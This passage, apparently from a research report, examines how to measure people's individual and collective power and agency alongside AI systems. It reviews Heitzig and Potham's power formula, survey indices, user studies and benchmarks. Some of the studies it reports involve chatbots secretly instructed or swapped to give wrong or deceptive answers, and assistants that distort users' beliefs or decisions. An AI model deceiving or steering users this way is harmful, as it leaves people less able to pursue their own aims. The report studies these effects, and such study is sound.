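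Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$ because it puts total helplessness as far below zero as total control is above it. If a person fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs, her power is $\log_2 k$. If chance alone decides and each outcome is equally likely, her power is $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$, which is $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta = 2$. This symmetry is not evidence of how much people care about reliability, so anyone who uses the formula should try several values of $\zeta$ and report whether the ranking of people or years changes.

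One advantage of $C$ over empowerment is that it can include human error. Take a person who is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. With 19 options, she has about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, she makes so many mistakes that her power falls to 1.5 bits. Her empowerment instead rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because it assumes she makes the best possible use of every option.

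The neutrality axiom, however, has much the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's assumption that all single options are equal, and it leads to the same problem. When every goal is certain, $I$ is the logarithm of the number of goals. A person who can secure a job or a house has 1 bit. If the researcher splits "a house" into houses of eight different colours, that person has nine goals and 3.2 bits. Heitzig and Potham recognise this distortion and suggest deriving the goals automatically from the states in the AI system's model of the world. That stops anyone from padding the list by hand, but the result then depends on how finely the model divides the world. They also mention weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them, which would help with the house colours but requires information about what people want, which they hoped to avoid needing.

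The sunrise problem from Abizadeh's test returns when goals can come true together. If the list includes tomorrow's sunrise and the next high tide, both have a capability close to 1, and the formula gives a person about 1 bit. An earlier version, in Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), avoids this by requiring each possible course of events to satisfy exactly one goal. A measure of influence should keep that restriction.

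Heitzig and Potham apply the formula to stylised situations and leave estimates for large, realistic ones to later work. An evaluator could start with a rough estimate by listing a few goals, such as getting a shift changed or a wrong decision reversed, and checking how often people who try succeed. But people tend to try when they expect to succeed, so their success rates will overstate everyone else's capability. Assigning goals to volunteers at random would give a fairer estimate.

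### Survey and index measures

Surveys ask people about their lives, so they don't need a model of the world. In a review for the United Nations Development Programme, Patil and Rovenskaya found no existing indicator that covers every aspect of agency. Many indicators meant to measure how people choose instead measure what they end up with. Three measures show the range of approaches.

The World Values Survey, run in dozens of countries since 1981, asks respondents to rate how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal). Analysts usually report country averages. Verme (2009), in *Happiness, Freedom and Control*, found that the answer predicts life satisfaction better than income, health or employment does. The question therefore measures something important, though contented people may simply give high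 ratings to everything. It also merges having options with controlling results, and because it is a single item, researchers can't check whether respondents answer consistently. Gallup's World Poll has a similar weakness, since it asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, and a person can be satisfied with very little freedom.

The Relative Autonomy Index measures people's reasons for acting. It comes from the work of the psychologists Richard Ryan and James Connell in the 1980s. In a version that researchers use in poorer countries, respondents rate from 1 to 4 how true each of three reasons is for something they do. The reasons are outside pressure or reward, avoiding blame, and valuing it themselves. The analyst multiplies these ratings by −2, −1 and +3 and adds the results, giving a score between −9 and 9. A farmer who answers 3, 2 and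 4 about her choice of crops scores −6 − 2 + 12 = 4.

Psychologists have tested this index much more thoroughly than the World Values Survey question, with mixed results. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2016) judged it a valid measure of women's autonomy in Chad. But the scoring assumes that motives lie on a single line from coerced to autonomous. Chemolli and Gagné (2014) found evidence against that assumption, while Sheldon and colleagues (2017) found evidence for it. Subtraction also discards information. Someone under almost no pressure who answers 1 to all three statements gets the same score, 0, as someone under heavy pressure who answers 4 to all three.

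The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, launched in 2012, relies more on concrete facts. Interviewers ask women and men in farming households about ten indicators in five areas: decisions about production, resources such as land and credit, control over income, community leadership, and use of time. The five areas have equal weight, and a person counts as empowered if they meet the standard on indicators that make up at least 80 per cent of the total weight. The full index combines individuals' results and compares women with men in the same household.

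Under the 80 per cent rule, a woman who has no say over how her household spends its money can still count as empowered, because control over income is a single indicator with a weight of exactly one-fifth. The index's developers piloted it in Bangladesh, Guatemala and Uganda and checked how sensitive the results were to the weights and cut-offs. A later, shorter version dropped several indicators, including a form of the Relative Autonomy Index that respondents had found hard to follow. Even apparently factual answers are uncertain, since Ambler and colleagues (2021) found that husbands and wives in Bangladesh often disagreed about who owned things and who made decisions.

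### Adaptive preferences

People sometimes stop wanting what they can't get. Sen used this tendency, known as adaptive preferences, to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they feel. Suppose a claims handler at the home insurer tries for a year to overturn the AI agents' mistakes, fails nearly every time, and comes to believe that the agents should make the final decisions. Her rating on the World Values Survey question may well go up. So may her score on the Relative Autonomy Index, because she now sincerely endorses what she does.

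Individual power handles this case better. Reversing a wrong decision stays on the list of goals even if she no longer wants it, and her capability for it is still low. But this works only if the list doesn't come from what people currently want. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing goals from the general knowledge of human aims in large language models. If a whole society had given up on a goal, a list based on its recent writing might leave it out. A list from before the change, or from people in freer circumstances, would be safer.

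Usage logs are even more likely to mislead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring the users of a deployed system partly by comparing how often they achieve their goals with how often they would by chance. If users stop attempting anything difficult, their success rate can rise while their options shrink.

Individual power does not capture pressure on what people want. In another version of Foster's example, a village chieftain pushes Jill towards teaching. If she could still become an engineer if she tried, her capabilities are unchanged. The Relative Autonomy Index would record the pressure if she recognised it as such. A study of both opportunity and process therefore needs both kinds of measure, though neither would detect influence so subtle that Jill took the chieftain's wishes for her own.

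### Felt control and real control

An office thermostat that isn't connected to anything can make people feel in control of the temperature. *Active Inference* (2026) formally distinguishes the control a person has from the control she believes she has. Objective empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and their actual consequences, and subjective empowerment is the same quantity calculated from the consequences she believes they have. Someone who thinks the disconnected thermostat has eight working settings has 3 bits of subjective empowerment and zero bits of objective empowerment.

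The World Values Survey question measures only felt control. The agriculture index includes some questions about whether a respondent could make a decision if she wanted to, which is the right counterfactual, but the answer is still her opinion. Individual power depends on a person's actual chances of success, and on her beliefs where they change her behaviour. An employee who wrongly thinks that nobody can overrule the agents won't try, so her capability is low, but it would not rise if she wrongly thought that she could overrule them.

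The gap is worth measuring in its own right. An evaluator at the insurer could ask staff how many of ten planted errors they expect to get corrected, then count how many they do. If they expect eight and manage two, a survey alone would have missed most of the problem. Better information would restore much of their influence, without any change to the software, if they expect two but could have managed eight.

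### Options that depend on an AI service

Suppose a woman can attain eight goals for certain with an AI service and only two without it. Her individual power is 3 bits with the service and 1 bit without. A survey taken while the service is working would reflect the higher figure, since none of the three questionnaires includes a question about what would happen if it stopped. The agriculture index comes closest to covering this, because it distinguishes assets that a woman owns, alone or jointly, from those she merely has around her.

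Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI system assume that it might break down at any step, which should discourage it from leaving people too dependent on it. But a small risk of failure has too little effect on measured power to show how dependent someone is. If the service has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the woman needs it, her capability for each of the six extra goals drops to 0.9, and her power falls only from 3 bits to 2.8. That figure doesn't show how badly off she would be in an outage. It is better to report her power with and without the service separately. The figure without the service should come from testing people who have used it for some time, because their unaided skills may have faded.

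These two numbers still don't measure how secure her options are. One person may run a freely available model on her own computer, while another rents the same abilities from a company that can raise the price, refuse certain requests or close her account. Both have 3 bits with the model and 1 bit without it, but the company has power only over the second person.

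## What studies of AI users show about individual agency

Studies of AI users have mostly measured things narrower than effective choice. They cover what people hand over in conversation, how well people work after losing access to an assistant, whether they catch the AI's mistakes, and how confident they feel. The same person can gain on some of these measures and lose on others.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

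*Who's in Charge?*, the largest of these studies, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its authors include Anthropic staff. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate or her judgments and actions don't reflect her own values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above nature, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

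A transcript seldom reveals a person's values or what she did next. The researchers therefore mostly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could distort beliefs, values or actions. A smaller Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger one then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild potential for distorted action, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

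| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Distorted action is the most common type at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level. The rating scale may partly explain this, since a single conversation rarely covers enough of someone's life to show that they delegate decisions in every part of it.

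The severe rates are also sensitive to small rating errors. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would meet it for every case that wasn't severe. Severe cases are so rare that one false alarm in every 2,600 conversations would mean half of the severe ratings for distorted beliefs were mistakes. The researchers warn against treating their figures as high-precision estimates.

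The differences between topics are more convincing because they are large. Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. The average across all conversations would therefore fall if people did more coding with Claude, even if nobody's personal life had changed.

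The researchers also looked for signs that users' beliefs or actions had actually been distorted, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

The researchers studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, particularly from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics can't explain all of the increase, though a change in which conversations people choose to rate might. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations are potentially disempowering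 and 40 are complaints about basic errors. If better models halved the complaints, the disempowering share would rise to 5 in 80, or 6.25 per cent, without anyone becoming less empowered.

Users gave these conversations more thumbs up than average. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, but it remained above average when they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant leaves people better able to pursue what they want.

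Situational disempowerment also differs from a loss of influence, because it is defined by what happens to people rather than what they can do. The woman with the misstated comment could still have written her own, so she kept her influence over the consultation but used it badly. Most measures of people's options take their beliefs and wants as given, so the study is particularly valuable for covering how these are shaped.

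### Skill after losing the assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested what people can do without AI after working with it. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants attempted 12 fraction problems and then three test problems. For the first 12 problems, one group had a sidebar with GPT-5, which had been given the solutions in advance. They lost access without warning before the test. Participants could skip problems, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

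| Trial | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial's 17-point gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 26 per cent of the control group but only 3 per cent of the AI group, which therefore kept more of its weak participants. The second trial screened everyone before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The second trial's figure is therefore the better one to cite for fractions.

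Within that trial's AI group, the 61 per cent who said they mainly used the assistant to get answers solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who used it for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. This suggests that asking for answers lowered scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who reported not using it at all solved 89 per cent. Not using the assistant can't have made them better at fractions than the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups scored similarly on a short, easy pretest. Self-selection may also explain part of the low score among people who asked for answers.

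Each session lasted about 15 minutes, and the test came immediately afterwards, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts or builds up. Liu and colleagues cite a study of high school students by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 made students do worse when they later worked without it. A version that acted more like a tutor did less harm.

### Wider options with less skill

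People can still achieve as much when their unaided skill declines. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS, and doesn't count that as disempowerment. Participants in Liu and colleagues' trials solved more problems than the control group while they had the assistant.

The clearest evidence that AI widens people's options comes from work that used to require colleagues. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, in which professionals developed product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work about as good as that of pairs without it. AI also helped technical and commercial staff come up with ideas outside their own specialisms. These employees could therefore achieve alone a goal that had depended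 on a willing colleague. However, the experiment assessed proposals, and employees who can write better ones may have no more say over which products the company launches.

Unaided skill still matters in at least three situations: when the AI service is unavailable, when learning other skills depends on it (as algebra depends on fractions), and when a person needs it to judge the AI's work. A claims handler at the home insurer who can no longer assess a claim is unable to use her power to overrule the agents, even if they never go offline.

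### Judgment and confidence

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people notice when an assistant is wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions designed to have tempting wrong answers. Some could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with working without AI, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

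If those effects held steady, a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than three-eighths of the time, so most people would get more answers right with a good assistant. But the 40-point gap between the two conditions is a rough measure of how much whoever controls the chatbot can influence its users' answers. Average accuracy doesn't show that influence, because the chatbot's owner can have it for years without using it.

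People's confidence doesn't reliably fall when an AI leads them to wrong answers. Shaw and Nave found that using the chatbot made people more confident even when they went on to answer wrongly. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with a deceptive one. Accuracy fell to about 20 per cent among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but participants' confidence stayed fairly stable. These experiments measured confidence in particular answers, which is related to feeling in control of one's life but much narrower.

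People can resist bad advice to some extent when they have a reason to. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. Putting money at stake partly reversed this, which suggests that participants could still suspend judgment but had become less willing to. When Shaw and Nave offered payments and gave feedback on each answer, a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. An evaluator should therefore test people with something at stake before concluding that they have lost the ability to judge.

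### How consultants divided the work

Professionals differ greatly in how much work they hand over to AI. In an experiment reported in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026), 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem that required them to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. The researchers used nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI to work out whether the consultant or the AI chose what to do, and which of them decided how to do it.

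| Group | Share | What to do | How to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Human | Largely AI, with constant back-and-forth |
| Centaurs | 14% | Human | Human, with AI for selected tasks |
| Self-automators | 27% | AI | AI |

Centaurs recommended the correct brand most often. Cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but the AI sometimes convinced them of a wrong answer, even after they asked it to check its work. Among self-automators, 44 per cent accepted the AI's output unchanged, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

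All the consultants had the same tools and instructions and settled into these styles on their own, so better analysts may have preferred to work as centaurs. The results therefore don't prove that working that way makes people more accurate. Candelon and colleagues also conclude that centaurs deepened their expertise, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators did neither, but a single task is weak evidence of how expertise develops over a career. Self-automators may be more common elsewhere, because these consultants were diligent and knew researchers were watching, according to co-author Hila Lifshitz in comments to MIT Sloan.

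In usage logs, a cyborg who argues with the AI for an hour and accepts its final draft can have the same acceptance rate as a self-automator who pastes in the first one. Even the full exchange doesn't settle who had influence, because a self-automator, like Abizadeh's godfather, might have got a different memo whenever she wanted one. To find out, the researchers would have had to vary what the consultants wanted, but everyone in the experiment had the same assignment.

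### Testing the models

Another approach is to test the assistants instead of their users. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) identified six behaviours that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, they used a language model to write 500 simulated user requests and sent these to 25 models. OpenAI's o3 then scored each response by deducting points for faults on a fixed list.

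| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respecting users' unusual values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

Anthropic's models had the highest overall score but the lowest score, 25 per cent, for respecting unusual values, such as a user's willingness to give up money for the sake of palindromes. On social boundaries, which cover requests that the assistant act as a partner or personal adviser, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent, while the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent.

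To check the grading, 468 people assessed 900 of the responses. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3 scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual humans averaged 0.32 against the other raters. O3's higher score supports using it as a grader, but the low agreement among humans shows how little people agree about what supporting agency means. For example, a user who has thought hard about a job offer and wants a direct recommendation may find that an assistant's refusal to give one leaves her with fewer options. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as an objective measure of agency.

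Their tests also stop after one reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults to test ten models on 809 measures of wellbeing, broadly defined to include agency, learning, health and relationships. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent. In the cases that human experts reviewed, their majority rating matched the automated verdict 83.3 per cent of the time.

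Benchmarks like these can compare models before release, which no study of real users can do. But a simulated teenager doesn't learn anything or become dependent. Finding out whether a model that scores well leaves real people more capable would take trials like Liu and colleagues'.

### From users to society

These studies measure outcomes within a task or a conversation, such as a solved fraction or a persuasive memo, not a person's influence on society. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes situational disempowerment from structural disempowerment, in which people have fewer ways to affect the systems they live under.

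Multiplying one user's gain by the number of users doesn't give the total gain, because people compete for influence. If a home insurer receives 100 appeals a month and grants the 20 strongest, a customer with an AI assistant might raise her chance of success from 20 to 40 per cent. A trial that gave the assistant to a few customers would then show that it doubles their influence. But once every customer has it, the insurer still grants 20 appeals and the average chance is 20 per cent again.

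A study of social influence would need to measure an outcome outside the conversation, such as a council's decisions, and vary what people ask for. Researchers could recruit residents who don't mind where a new bus shelter goes and randomly choose which of two sites each resident requests. If councils pick the first site 60 per cent of the time when residents request it and 40 per cent when they request the other, a request raises a site's chance of being chosen by 20 percentage points. Because the requests are random, this difference can't be explained by residents wanting what the council would have done anyway.

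The researchers could then give AI assistants to everyone in some towns, a tenth of residents in others and nobody in the rest. Comparing the towns would show whether one resident's gain comes at another's expense. The study would have to run long enough for councils to adapt, perhaps by using AI to sort the extra letters, and should continue after residents lose the assistants. It would also need many towns, since 3,000 residents in 30 towns provide only 30 councils to compare. It would still cover only decisions minor enough for researchers to assign people's requests at random, so it would reveal little about residents' influence over a national election.

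## Combining individual measures into one total

Finding out whether a town's or country's total influence has risen requires a rule for combining individual scores. Choosing the rule means deciding whether scores can be compared between people, how much inequality should affect the total, and how the total should change when people join or leave the group.

### Comparing one person with another

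In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn people's separate rankings of options into a single social ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way around this result is to use more information than rankings provide, including comparisons of different people's well-being.

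Heitzig and Potham base their measure on probabilities, so everyone's capability runs from 0 to 1 and nobody can dominate the total by having unlimited utility. But a person's measured power also depends on how finely the researcher describes their goals, and the level of detail can differ between people.

Suppose Ana has 2 bits of power and Ben has 4 in one year, and each has 3 in the next. The sum is 6 bits in both years, while the lower score rises from 2 to 3. If the researcher had split each of Ana's goals into four equally attainable ones, her score would be 2 bits higher in both years. The sum would still be the same in both years, but the lower score would now fall from 4 to 3. To compare sums, the researcher only needs Ana's gains to be comparable with Ben's losses, but to favour the worst-off, the researcher must also identify who they are. Researchers who favour the worst-off should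 therefore describe everybody's goals at the same level of detail.

### Heitzig and Potham's formula

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power $I_h$ of each person $h$ as follows:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}, \qquad \xi>0$$

With $\xi = 1$, the formula turns each person's power into a shortfall that halves with every extra bit. The shortfall is 1/2 for someone with 1 bit and 1/8 for someone with 3 bits. Adding the shortfalls and converting the result back into bits gives $P$. Two people with 3 bits each have a combined shortfall of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so $P = 2$. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, their bits still add up to 6, but their combined shortfall is 1/32 + 1/2 = 17/32, so $P$ is about 0.91.

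Nine axioms lead to this form, in five steps.

1. $P$ depends only on individual powers, no matter who has which, and rises smoothly when anyone's power rises. A person who is equally powerful in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher. For a given number of people, $P$ must therefore depend on a sum with one term per person.
2. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. The terms must therefore have the same form at every population size and shrink to zero as power grows.
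3. Delaying everyone's goals equally, which subtracts the same number of bits from everybody, leaves rankings unchanged. Each term must then be proportional to the person's bits, grow exponentially with them, or be a negative exponential, $-2^{-\xi I}$, up to constants.
4. Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises $P$. Alternatively, some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up. Either axiom leaves only the negative exponential.
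5. When there is only one person, power over two unconnected parts of life adds up. This produces the logarithm.

Step 4 is redundant because it excludes only two shapes, both of which grow without limit, and step 2 already rules those out. Anyone who agrees that an all-powerful newcomer should change nothing, and that equal delays shouldn't matter, has already accepted an aversion to inequality. Someone who prefers a plain sum has to reject step 2.

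The additivity in step 5 doesn't extend to groups, so a researcher can't calculate $P$ for separate parts of life and add the results. If two people each have 2 bits of power at work and 3 at home, $P$ is 1 for work and 2 for home, but 4 for both together.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The axioms don't determine $\xi$, which sets how strongly the formula protects people with little power. Heitzig and Potham prove that taking a person's last bit, which leaves her with one option instead of two, always lowers $P$ if the only people who gain are at most $2^\xi - 1$ others who also started with 1 bit. In the earlier version of their paper, they choose $\xi = 1$ for this reason and relate it to the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

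But $2^1 - 1$ is 1, so this choice protects a person's last bit only against gains to one other person. Suppose three people have 1 bit each, so their combined shortfall is 1.5. If one drops to zero and the other two rise to 3 bits each, the shortfall falls to 1 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.25, so $P$ goes up. Protecting one person's last bit against gains to a million people would require a $\xi$ of about 20, and against gains to eight billion, about 33.

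*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) studies the same kind of question for money, namely how much of one person's income a rule protects when others stand to gain. For $P$ with $\xi = 1$, if everyone starts equal, gains to one other person can make up for a loss of just under 1 bit, and gains to 1,023 others can make up for a loss of just under 10 bits. The latter loss would reduce someone with 1,024 options to barely more than one.

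Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme. It does in small groups, but in a large population $\xi = 1$ gives an individual little protection. A legislature that wants everyone to keep some minimum of choice should set that minimum separately instead of relying on $P$.

For people with many options, $\xi = 1$ allows fairly ordinary trade-offs. Making up for taking one of 100 certain options from one person requires giving two more to somebody else who has 100, or five more to somebody who has 200.

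### When the population changes

Adding a person with any finite amount of power lowers $P$, because it adds another shortfall. For two people with 3 bits each, $P$ is 2. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers it to 1.42, although nobody has lost any power. If a population doubles and the distribution of power stays the same, $P$ falls by exactly 1 bit. Removing a person raises $P$. In the pair with 5 bits and 1 bit, $P$ rises from 0.91 to 5 if the less powerful person disappears from the data.

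These results make more sense if we read $P$ as disempowerment with a minus sign in front, as Heitzig and Potham suggest when it is negative. Everyone who is less than all-powerful contributes some disempowerment. Heitzig and Potham designed $P$ to guide an AI system's choices about a given set of people, not to compare countries or decades, and they expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings.

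A statistician can remove the effect of population size by averaging the shortfalls instead of adding them:

$$E=-\frac{1}{\xi}\log_2\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}\right)$$

Economists call this the Kolm-Pollak equally distributed equivalent. It is the amount of power that would count as much as the actual distribution if all $n$ people had it. For two people with 5 bits and 1 bit, $E$ is 1.91. As $\xi$ grows, $E$ moves from the mean towards the score of the worst-off person. *A scalable optimization approach for equitable facility location* (2024) applies the same idea to how far residents must travel to a resource, where the equivalent is the average distance plus a penalty for inequality.

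$E$ still rises when the least powerful person dies. A safer comparison uses a fixed list of people, with a separate list for newborns, and gives anyone who dies a score of zero. In the pair with 5 bits and 1 bit, the death of the less powerful person would then reduce $E$ from 1.91 to 0.96.

An all-powerful person has no shortfall, so a dictator's power affects $P$ only through what other people lose. Heitzig and Potham want this because they worry mainly about disempowerment and don't want an AI system to get credit for making powerful people more powerful.

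However, turning an existing member of the group into a dictator removes that person's shortfall. Suppose three people have eight certain options each, so $P$ is 1.42, and one of them becomes all-powerful. If the other two drop to six options each, $P$ still rises, to 1.58. It falls only if they lose more than a third of their options. In a country of a million people, $P$ falls if the others lose more than a millionth of their options, so the ruler's own gain hardly matters.

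A ruler's capacity to dominate people can also reduce their measured capabilities to some extent, even if he has not yet interfered with anyone. Heitzig and Potham predict other people's behaviour by averaging over all the goals those people might have. If a quarter of a ruler's possible goals would lead him to close a newspaper, its editor's chance of publishing falls by a quarter, whatever the ruler wants today.

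### The same people under different rules

The table applies five rules to a group of four people, with a fifth person added in the last row. The threshold is 2 bits, and $\xi$ is 1.

| Situation | Power in bits | Sum | Mean | Minimum | People at or above 2 bits | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| One person far ahead | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.59 |
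| One person shut out | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.25 |
| Everyone loses 1 bit | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A newcomer arrives | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 14 | 2.8 | 2 | 5 | 0.42 |

The sum and the mean are the same in the first three situations, so neither can detect concentration. The threshold count doesn't change when everybody loses half their options. It could also go up if officials helped only the people just below the cut-off. The minimum would be 0 whether one person or a million were shut out.

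$P$ and the minimum can rank the two unequal situations differently. With $\xi = 1$, $P$ is lower when one person is far ahead, because three people with 1 bit have a larger combined shortfall than one person with none. With $\xi = 2$, $P$ is lower when one person has 0 bits. An analyst who uses $P$ should therefore report it for several values of $\xi$.

Even the plain sum of bits builds in a view about inequality, because each extra bit doubles a person's options. The equal group and the group with one person far ahead both total 12 bits. If we added options with certain outcomes instead, the equal group would have 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 32 and the unequal group would have 512 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 518, which would make the unequal group look about 16 times better off.

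The total can also depend on whether people or moments are combined first. Suppose two colleagues take turns as chair, each with 5 bits of power in office and 1 bit out of it. Heitzig and Potham combine people at each moment before combining moments, so the pair looks unequal every year. They also describe the reverse order, which first combines each person's years into lifetime power. The colleagues would then look roughly equal, as would young and old people if everyone gained influence with age.

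For public reporting, the mean and the share of people below a stated threshold are easier to interpret than $P$. Publishing them with the population size and the full distribution would let readers combine the individual measures by a different rule.

### What people can do together

Combined individual scores may not measure what a group can do, whichever rule is used to combine them. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* discusses an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten people are in a locked room, and each can reach a key. The door will open for only one of them and then lock for good. Nobody leaves, so each person remains free to go. The sum of their individual freedoms therefore seems as large as it would be if all ten could leave.

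If each of ten people can stay or leave and can count on the others to stay, each has 1 bit, and the sum is 10 bits. But only 11 joint results are possible, because either nobody leaves or exactly one person does. That is about 3.5 bits, whereas 10 bits would require 1,024 possible results.

Heitzig and Potham's measure gives a very different figure, because it is calculated without assuming that the others will stay. Suppose each of them is as likely to want to leave as to stay, and chance decides who gets out if several try. Someone who wants to leave succeeds about 20 per cent of the time. With $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting, each person has $\log_2(1^2 + 0.2^2)$, or about 0.06 bits, and the sum for all ten is about 0.6. The group could still bring about any of the 11 results if its members agreed on one, so the sum can be far above or far below what they can do jointly.

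*Does collective unfreedom matter?* nevertheless defends adding up individuals' freedom. It counts each prisoner as less free because the others have the power to lock her in, even if they never use it. It also considers an alternative, counting only freedoms that everyone could exercise at once.

It also objects that anyone who counts the freedom of groups must decide which groups matter. One person may belong to a social class, a religious community and the set of people who share her surname. Heitzig and Potham mention the option of measuring every group's power over its collective goals, but even ten people form 1,023 groups, including groups of one. A more practical approach is to test a few groups that could plausibly act together, such as a union or a tenants' association, and report their collective ability separately from any total of individual scores.

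### When each person has an agent

An AI assistant that increases one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user and a bystander moving around a grid while an assistant shifted boxes to increase the user's empowerment. In 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that wasn't trying to help the user. The simulated bystanders couldn't learn to work around the assistant, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to real settings.

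In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when everyone has an agent. They ran up to five AI models in 77 scenarios where simulated users competed for something scarce: a computing budget, places in a software release, clinic appointments, or a shared order or booking. Either a single agent, the coordinator, acted for everyone, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The researchers chose requests that one agent could handle, so that differences would reflect coordination rather than ability.

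| Task and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best achievable value | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: share of the best achievable value | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
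| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator fulfilled it about twice as often as the teams did. Of the four tasks, this comes closest to measuring influence, because it tests whether the result reflects what a person wants. The messaging system was part of the problem, since the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 per cent of completed team runs but had received it before acting in only 47 to 67 per cent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams fulfilled the request in 73 per cent of them, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the block.

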